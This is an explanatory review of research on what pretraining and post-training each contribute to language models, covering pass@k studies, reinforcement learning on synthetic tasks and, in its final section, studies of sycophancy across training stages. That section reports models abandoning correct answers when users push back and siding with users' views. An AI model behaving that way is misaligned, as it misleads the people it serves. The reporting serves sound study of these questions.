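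Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However", or in refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

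These percentages understate the effect of post-training, because the base model always predicts each word from the chat model's preceding text. Once the chat model has opened with "sorry", any competent text predictor will go on to refuse. One changed word can decide whether a user gets instructions for making a poison, and most of the words after it will count as unchanged.

Lin and colleagues thought that programming, mathematics and tool use might still need training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly attributes much of the gap between base and chat models to a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but finds reasoning less superficial.

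### The reply from mathematics and news

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the earlier experiments had mostly tested chat. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time, apparently because they were more conversational. Preference scores like LIMA's are therefore poor evidence of mathematical ability.

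They also varied the number of examples, D, for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy P rose roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

which means that each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 4, the factor would be about 1.19, and going from 1,000 examples to 8,000 would turn 30% into 50%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. If post-training only taught format, the curve should have flattened when the formatting did.

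However, we cannot tell from the curve whether the extra examples taught the model new arithmetic or made it more reliable at using arithmetic it already knew.

New facts are a clearer case. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended, such as Miley Cyrus having Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. They fine-tuned on these events, then asked questions that needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, and the score of a copy first trained on multi-step reasoning rose from 27% to 55%.

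Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their fine-tuning results give little support for this, because the base model gained 25 points and the copy with reasoning training gained 28, from a higher starting score. They have better evidence that reasoning training helps a model use a fact it is given in the prompt. When they put the event in the prompt, the base model gained 22 points and the copy with reasoning training gained 44.

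So post-training can add knowledge, which means that not all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. But adding knowledge of a hundred news events is consistent with LIMA's hypothesis, which was that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

### Measuring the help in bits

Part of the trouble was that nobody had a common measure for a prompt, a training set and a change to the parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose one, which they call task complexity. Write T for a task, δ for a target score, and θ for the parameters of a trained model. Then

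C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T,

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length, if the program may also use the model θ for free.

The information a model holds about a task is the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that does it with the model. A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would have to encode English, arithmetic and a good deal of common sense, so it would presumably be very long. With a pretrained model, the program might need little more than a prompt. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a pretrained model makes the required program short for many hard tasks.

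No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short ones and treat the length of each as an upper bound on the minimum. Their programs are Python scripts that contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of extra parameters. They count every bit of the script but not the standard software libraries it uses.

Some of the programs are tiny. One that is 4,358 bits (545 bytes) long brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Pretraining was essential. With the best program found for each, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 67.6%, while a version with random parameters scored 1.1%.

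The last few points required much longer programs. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on instruction following. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, needed 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte (10,000 bits) made almost no difference to either model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and post-training makes it easy to access. That interpretation fits the 545-byte program, which is too short to teach arithmetic, but it fits the 6.2-gigabyte program poorly. SmolLM3 itself takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a program of that length has room for an entire replacement model. If a base model needs that much help to do a task, it is hard to claim that it could already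 do it.

Besides reducing the program length needed, post-training raised the best score that any program reached. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. It is unclear how much of this gain reflects general skill, because both models' post-training data included training problems for these two tests.

The framework explains why the earlier papers seemed to conflict. How much help a base model needs depends on the target score, and Raghavendra and colleagues used a higher target than the one in LIMA. For this reason, Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

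### Letting the base model try again

The tests so far mostly concern fine-tuning and chat. For reinforcement learning on tasks, researchers usually let the base model make many attempts and compute pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten test problems on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 5%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves eight of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other two, so its pass@1 is 72%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model's expected score rises to 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%, but the trained model's only reaches 80%. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 32 attempts. Whether training appears to have added ability or removed it therefore depends on how many attempts are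 allowed.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with real models. Standard reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 without extending the range of problems the model could solve at large k, and sometimes narrowed that range, according to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The base model also already gave high probability to the trained models' solutions.

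This narrowing is now called pass@k inversion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training commits the model to one way of answering and suppresses rarer ones that would sometimes have worked. Problems far beyond the base model don't contribute, since it wasn't solving them before training.

One weakness of pass@k as a measure of ability is that someone with the answer key has to pick out the correct attempt. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) selected responses without an answer key. They asked whether a base model could reason better if sampling favoured the responses that were already most likely under the model. Their method samples whole responses in proportion to p^α, where p is the probability of the response and α is greater than 1.

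Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model stick to likely words. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. The first opening has a 40% chance and leads to a single continuation. The second has a 60% chance and splits evenly into three continuations, each with a 20% chance overall. With α = 2, the method squares the chance of each complete solution, so the first opening gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and the second gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12. The model then takes the first opening 57% of the time. A lower temperature instead squares the chances of the openings themselves, giving 0.16 and 0.36, and the model takes the first only 31% of the time. Karan and Du's method therefore favours an opening with one likely continuation over an opening with several less likely ones, which is useful when an early mistake can ruin the rest of the solution.

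Summing p^α over all possible responses is infeasible, so the method samples from it approximately. The model drafts a passage, then rewrites it from a randomly chosen point onward. The method keeps one of the two versions, using a rule based on their probabilities, and repeats the process. It needs no training, new data or checker.

This sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It did better than reinforcement learning on HumanEval, a programming test unlike the mathematics used in the reinforcement learning. It also avoided the loss of variety across attempts that reinforcement learning causes. This is the cleanest evidence for elicitation, because the method uses only the base model's own probabilities. However, one of the three models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already had post-training, so its result can't be attributed to pretraining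 alone.

### Twenty-nine problems out of twenty-nine

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the behaviour and internals of Alibaba's small Qwen models. They collected 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved an average of 23.5% of the problems with one attempt, 78% with eight and 100% with 64, so it could already solve every problem that training had "fixed".

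Much of the improvement from training was in how answers were formatted. In another run, an answer received a reward only if it was correct and inside a particular wrapper. A short period of training raised the share of answers that met both conditions from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of correct answers in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

To see what had changed inside the model, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that researchers can try to label. They trained one autoencoder on the model before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that reinforcement learning had strengthened responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters. When Du and colleagues added those features to the activity of the model from before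 reinforcement learning, 19.2% of its answers were correct and properly wrapped, about as many as after training.

But in the same study, training for 2,000 more steps raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain in reasoning rather than formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

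They also found a group of features that mattered for arithmetic itself. Removing these from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but switching them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. Their activity faded over the course of an answer in the base model but lasted in the trained model. So the trained model seems to sustain a computation that the base model starts and then drops. In that sense training elicited a computation the base model already had, but sustaining it over a long solution could make the difference between always failing and usually succeeding.

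### When many attempts become guessing

A large k can also overstate the base model's ability. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 16 random guesses include the right answer at least once 99% of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63% of the time. So when a base model first reaches the right answer on its 700th attempt, it may have found a rare chain of reasoning or just guessed the number.

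Guessing is much less of a problem with sixty-four attempts at GSM8K, especially since the base model was right on almost a quarter of its first attempts. The problem grows as k rises and p shrinks, and people cite those cases as evidence that a skill was deeply buried. To rule out guessing there, someone has to read the reasoning as well as check the answer. Guessing is far less likely to succeed when a program has to pass a thorough set of tests or a computer checks a proof line by line.

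### Twenty steps in a row

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained for much longer than earlier studies and reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed at every attempt. They conclude that reinforcement learning can find "genuinely new solution pathways entirely absent in base models", given enough training and unfamiliar enough tasks.

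Byrnes has two doubts about this. The paper says that base models fail however many attempts they get, but its graphs stop at 256 attempts per problem. He also suspects that the tasks in question need long answers with many steps, like his twenty-step problem. The table fills in that example, on the assumption that the steps are independent:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all twenty right | Attempts needed on average |
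|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about a million |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 |

A pass@256 test would record the model in the first row as unable to do the task and the model in the last row as good at it. But if someone could check each step as the model produced it, the first model would need only ten tries per step on average, or 200 in all, to finish the solution. It lacks reliability, or a checker, and Byrnes sees no new pathway in adding either.

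The table also helps explain how training could get from the first row to the last. Training can't start with the twenty-step problem, because the model never solves it and there is no success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that some outside structure has to come first, and shorter problems can provide it. The model solves a two-step problem 1% of the time at the start, which is often enough for training to find and reward those successes. If that practice raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model will occasionally solve the twenty-step problem, and training can then continue on that problem directly.

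Real reasoning steps are not independent, and much of the difficulty is choosing which one to take. Byrnes guesses that a base model has learned the moves of human reasoning, such as pressing on, backtracking or trying another strategy, but has a poor sense of when to make each. People rarely write down why they abandoned an approach when they did and not earlier, so a model learns this timing poorly from imitation. He thinks this timing is the main thing that reinforcement learning adds.

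He doesn't think *ProRL* contradicts his count of information either. Raising the chance of a solution from one in 10^20 to 36% takes about 65 doublings, or 65 bits. But random typing would have been far less likely to produce a solution that long, and imitation supplied all of the increase from that chance to one in 10^20.

Whether the jump to 36% counts as elicitation or a new capability depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose a company tests a base model for the ability to break into a computer network, a job with many steps, and sees no success in 10,000 attempts. If it concludes that the post-trained model will be harmless too, it could be badly wrong, even though post-training may add no single step that the base model lacked. For predicting what the post-trained model can do, then, the capability is new. Someone who wants to predict whether reinforcement learning will lead models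 to ideas no human has had would look at whether the individual steps are new. Using human ideas more reliably can achieve a lot, but it is a different process from finding new ones.

People who say that capability comes from pretraining usually mean what a model can get done, so it makes more sense to count whole solutions when judging the two-stage picture. By that count, post-training supplies capability in *ProRL*'s cases even if Byrnes's explanation of them is correct.

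### Small models and long-open problems

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The studies by Karan and Du and by Du and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the runs in the second study were short. Byrnes himself warns against relying on the sampling studies, because they are old by the standards of the field and did not use the leading companies' methods.

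By the summer of 2026, frontier systems had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. No human had written down the answers for a model to imitate, and guessing cannot explain a correct proof.

Byrnes replied that such results still rest on human ideas. A mathematician with the right background can follow a new AI-generated proof fairly quickly, using concepts she already has. He compares this to learning a stranger's name, and contrasts it with the years a teenager would need to go from a first course in number theory to current research. He grants that reinforcement learning can build a body of knowledge from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it surpassed centuries of human chess and Go theory after about three days of training. But he thinks language models take in knowledge that people have built and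 adjust it slightly. He made this argument in July 2026, and AI systems have settled many more open problems since.

The reply is a reasonable account of where the concepts came from, but it doesn't show that the base models could have produced the proofs. A proof made entirely of familiar moves can still be a much larger version of the twenty-step problem, one that no feasible number of samples would solve. Experts may also easily follow a proof that was very hard to find.

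The direct test would be to sample the base models behind these systems thousands of times on the same problems, but outside researchers can't do that because the companies keep those models private. Even if a base model produced a proof on its ten-thousandth attempt, researchers still wouldn't know whether it had worked out how to combine the steps or had seen something similar in its trillions of tokens of training text. This is easier to determine when researchers write all of the training data themselves.

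## Models trained from scratch on artificial tasks

Some researchers pretrain a small model entirely on data generated by a program they wrote, so they know exactly what it has seen. If the program never produced a problem with more than ten steps, the model can't have memorised the solution to one with fifteen. If it solves fifteen-step problems only after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning must have added something. Researchers can also change one ingredient of the pretraining data and retrain the model from scratch to see what difference it makes.

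Researchers can use less compute by taking a released model and teaching it a newly invented task. The model can't have seen the task before, but it may have learned something from the web that helps. Some of the best-known results come from experiments of this kind, so they are a little less conclusive than they first appear.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave each a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Other functions reverse a string or delete its vowels. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released by Meta, and it could not guess from a name what a function did.

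In the first stage of training, the model solved problems that each used one function, and the prompt showed the function's code. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it learned what each function name meant. In the second stage, they applied reinforcement learning to problems that nest one function inside another. For instance, reversing the output of func_16 turns "tiheass" into "saehit". These prompts gave only the function names, and the reward depended only on the final string. The test problems combined functions that the second stage had not used.

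Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems that nest two functions. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. The gain required both nested problems and reinforcement learning. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning on single functions only, it reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on two functions and near zero on three. Another model was trained on two-function problems by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model attempts the problems and then learns by imitating its own correct answers. It got only 15% of new two-function problems right and never passed 2.6% on three.

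An earlier paper, *OMEGA* (2025), found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each skill but rarely helped with problems that needed two of them together. The first comparison may also explain this result, because the training in *OMEGA* never rewarded the model for combining skills.

Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before it, the model usually ignored or misread the nesting in a three-function problem. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was carrying out one of the functions incorrectly.

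When the models had many attempts at each problem, the results depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts rose, much as base models did in Yue and colleagues' pass@k tests. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems that the base models could already solve.

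The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

However, Llama had already been trained on a great deal of computer code, in which programmers constantly apply one function to the output of another. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) objects that reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified a pattern of composition that the model already had, so that it learned to apply this pattern to new functions.

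### Inside, just beyond and far beyond the pretrained range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all the data. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. In a typical problem, the model is given how the numbers of schools in several invented cities depend on one another and has to work out how many high schools one city has. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

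They then trained four copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on 200,000 samples at a different difficulty: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

On test problems within the pretrained range, all four kinds of training improved pass@1 but did not change pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so training could improve little except reliability.

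Just beyond the range, at 11 to 14 operations, the base model still solved some problems given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of this difficulty raised pass@128, so the model could now solve problems it could not solve before.

The base model solved almost none of the problems with 15 to 20 operations, far beyond the range, even in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on these longer problems too, although the model had never trained on a problem with 15 operations or more. Training on problems that were already easy, or so hard that the model rarely solved them, did not bring these gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when the problems lie at its "edge of competence".

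A further experiment pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, plus a varying share of problems from a second setting with different objects and wording. The pretraining problems in the second setting had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

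These results count against the exclusivity claim, that post-training adds no capability. They also give reason not to credit the new capability to reinforcement learning alone. Two models with identical post-training could end up with very different skills because one had seen a few easy examples much earlier.

### New steps, or better use of old ones

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked for new reasoning patterns and found none. They trained a small released Qwen model on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like hours on a clock. Each problem replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols. The model had to either apply a list of operations to a known number or find an unknown starting number from the result.

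There are two ways to solve either kind. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy with a known number but produces an equation if the number is unknown. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations one at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. All three then had reinforcement learning on longer problems:

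| Solutions in fine-tuning | Accuracy on longer problems before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model quickly learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only model never discovered backward reasoning, although it would have helped with half of the problems. Reinforcement learning could still make a known method much more reliable, taking the backward-only model from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown starting number.

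Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, using chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems. Without any chains in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

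Abdulsalam and colleagues found something new in a model they trained from scratch solely on rewriting strings according to a set of rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They pretrained the model on long sequences in which each step applied one rule, which could shorten or lengthen the string. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to a particular single letter.

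The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the hardest two of five difficulty levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned two kinds of shortcuts, neither of which appeared in pretraining. It skipped intermediate steps, rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of first as "bc", and it made several independent replacements at once.

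The length limit makes the base model look weaker than it was. With a higher limit, it might have reached some of the same answers by the longer method. But the shortcuts are still a problem for the view that reinforcement learning only makes familiar steps more reliable. In Byrnes's twenty-step example, the steps stay the same and the chance of getting each one right goes up, whereas here the steps themselves changed.

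Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules, probably because it imitates everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid step that didn't prevent success. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, by contrast, compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and makes steps less likely if they are more common in the failures.

Pretraining still mattered, because the shortcuts appeared only if the pretraining data had often placed several shortening steps in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of such steps about the same but scattered them, the model didn't reliably develop shortcuts, so it needed practice in sequences of steps as well as knowledge of the rules.

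They repeated the main result with Qwen3-4B, a released model 40 times the size of Zhang's, on simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time. Its starting version rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also reduced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X on seven of nine circuits, although no demonstration contained that shortcut and no training problem required it.

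The disagreement with *Select and Improve* is partly about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a different overall approach, such as backward reasoning in a model that had only seen forward reasoning. They might well count a shortcut built from known rules as an improvement to an old approach. Neither experiment shows reinforcement learning producing a method with no clear precedent in the earlier data.

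### Chess games and unfinished models

Data that is less artificial can produce a mixture of these effects in a single run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess because a computer can check every move and the researchers could choose which human games the models learned from. They pretrained models on those games, fine-tuned them on examples of considering possible continuations, and then gave them chess puzzles, rewarding them only if they found every move of the solution.

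Models that predicted human games better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. These gains and losses help explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 barely changed in the larger models. Pass@k can therefore stay flat even when a model starts solving new problems, because it may also start failing others.

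Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and other documents, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, 8% of the planned pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

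Depending on the random seed, some runs on copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens into pretraining never improved, and the figures above come from runs that worked. Performance on competition problems was also harder to improve. On those problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning far more than making the model four times larger did.

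Bansal and colleagues also found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the training stage before it. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but after supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, which they say narrowed the model's range of solutions. Variety in the examples probably matters, because fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did.

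A model can start learning from rewards long before it has finished learning from text. Developers usually finish pretraining first, but that is a choice about how to use compute, and skills can develop in a different order.

### Amplification, composition and acquisition

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the studies disagree because their models differed before reinforcement learning began. Qu asks whether a model at that stage ever produces a complete correct solution in the number of attempts that training allows, and whether it can perform each component skill when told which one to use.

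If a model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, it is in the amplification regime, and reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never produces a whole solution, it is composition-limited. If it also lacks a necessary skill, it is acquisition-limited.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Doing G first gives 78213, and F then gives 82137, so the model has to get the order right. Each test problem used two to four operations and included both F and G. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small released model:

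| What the model learned first | Accuracy on F and G alone | Combined problems before reinforcement learning: pass@1, pass@64 | Combined problems after: pass@1, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F and G separately | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100%, 100% | 6.4%, 18.0% | 45.2%, 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100%, 100% | 75.1%, 89.3% | 98.8%, 100% |

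The model that has learned only F is acquisition-limited. It can't solve a problem that requires G, so it never receives a reward, and more attempts won't help until it is trained on G.

Teaching the model G makes it composition-limited. It performs both operations perfectly but still never solves a problem that combines them, and reinforcement learning still doesn't help. This is the most surprising row in the table, because one might expect a model that can perform both operations to combine them eventually.

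With a hundred examples of combined problems, the model now succeeds occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes it succeed about seven times as often on the first attempt. It also solves far more problems within 64 attempts, so training has done more than help it reach, on the first attempt, answers it could already find. With 300 examples, the model is in the amplification regime. It can already solve most of the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly makes it reliable.

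The same reasoning explains most of the results above. Zhang's problems with 2 to 10 operations showed amplification. At 11 to 14 operations, the model had the skills and succeeded just often enough to learn. It was probably acquisition-limited in the setting that pretraining had left out. Yuan's and Krishnamurthy's results may conflict because their first rewarded problems differed in difficulty. Yuan's model started with two functions, where it could sometimes succeed, while Krishnamurthy's started with chains of three to five parts and may never have earned a reward.

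As in the twenty-step example, easier problems can supply the first successes. Yuan's model learned to solve four-function problems this way, and Abdulsalam's learned to solve strings that its base version could not. Qu found a similar case by accident. A small Gemma model from Google had learned F and G separately and solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. According to the logs, it had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few lucky successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

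There is less evidence that checking for component skills is useful. Three models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 combined examples scored almost zero on G by itself, but they sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution, and reinforcement learning improved them. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills predicts anything beyond what whole solutions already predict. For now, the best guide to whether reinforcement learning will work is whether the model sometimes earns a reward.

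### What carries over to large models

The general finding that reinforcement learning can build solutions a base model practically never produces, but needs something to build from, probably carries over. Abdulsalam's results on circuits and Bansal's on ordinary mathematics problems both suggest this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

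The specific numbers don't apply to large models. The 1% threshold comes from a tiny model trained only on generated word problems, and a model trained on much of the web may need far fewer examples of a new setting, or none. No one can list all the component skills in a real piece of research or software engineering, which can usually be done well in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether a large model lacks a skill or is failing to combine the ones it has.

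Failures in small models are an even poorer guide to frontier systems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught a 4-billion-parameter model to combine programming skills, but the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of solution. Frontier systems have much larger base models and far more reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't establish a limit for them.

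These experiments all measure skill, not disposition. A string problem has one right answer, no user to flatter and no conflict between what someone wants and what is true. Zhang's word problems mention schools, but nobody in them wants anything, so the model has no characters to imitate. The experiments can show that post-training adds capability, but not whether a base model already has leanings or how easily later training changes them. To study that, researchers need models trained on text about people, which means giving up control over most of the training text.

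## Following sycophancy and stated values through training checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same questions to see when a disposition appears.

Most of this work is about sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user's view or self-image without new evidence. Sycophancy is a useful test of the two-stage picture because no developer tried to teach it, and many people thought they knew which stage was responsible. If motivation comes from post-training, a base model should not favor the user's side.

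### Why people blamed preference training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree with people. Its best-known source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. In 15,000 human comparisons of responses, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded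 that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had reported something similar in 2022, in a paper often cited on sycophancy. Their models agreed with users about equally often after any number of reinforcement-learning steps, including zero. They suggested this might be because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted the paper's result in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) but could not reproduce it with OpenAI's models. The base model davinci-002 gave the user's side an average probability of about 53%, where 50% would mean no leaning.

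Newer evidence also weakens the claim about raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

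Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Human choices can therefore reward flattery, but how much depends on who is choosing and the topic.

### Scores at each stage

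Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests. SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, disputes the answers, and measures how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, which comes from Perez's paper, users describe themselves and their beliefs and then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, and a judge checks whether the response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

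| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
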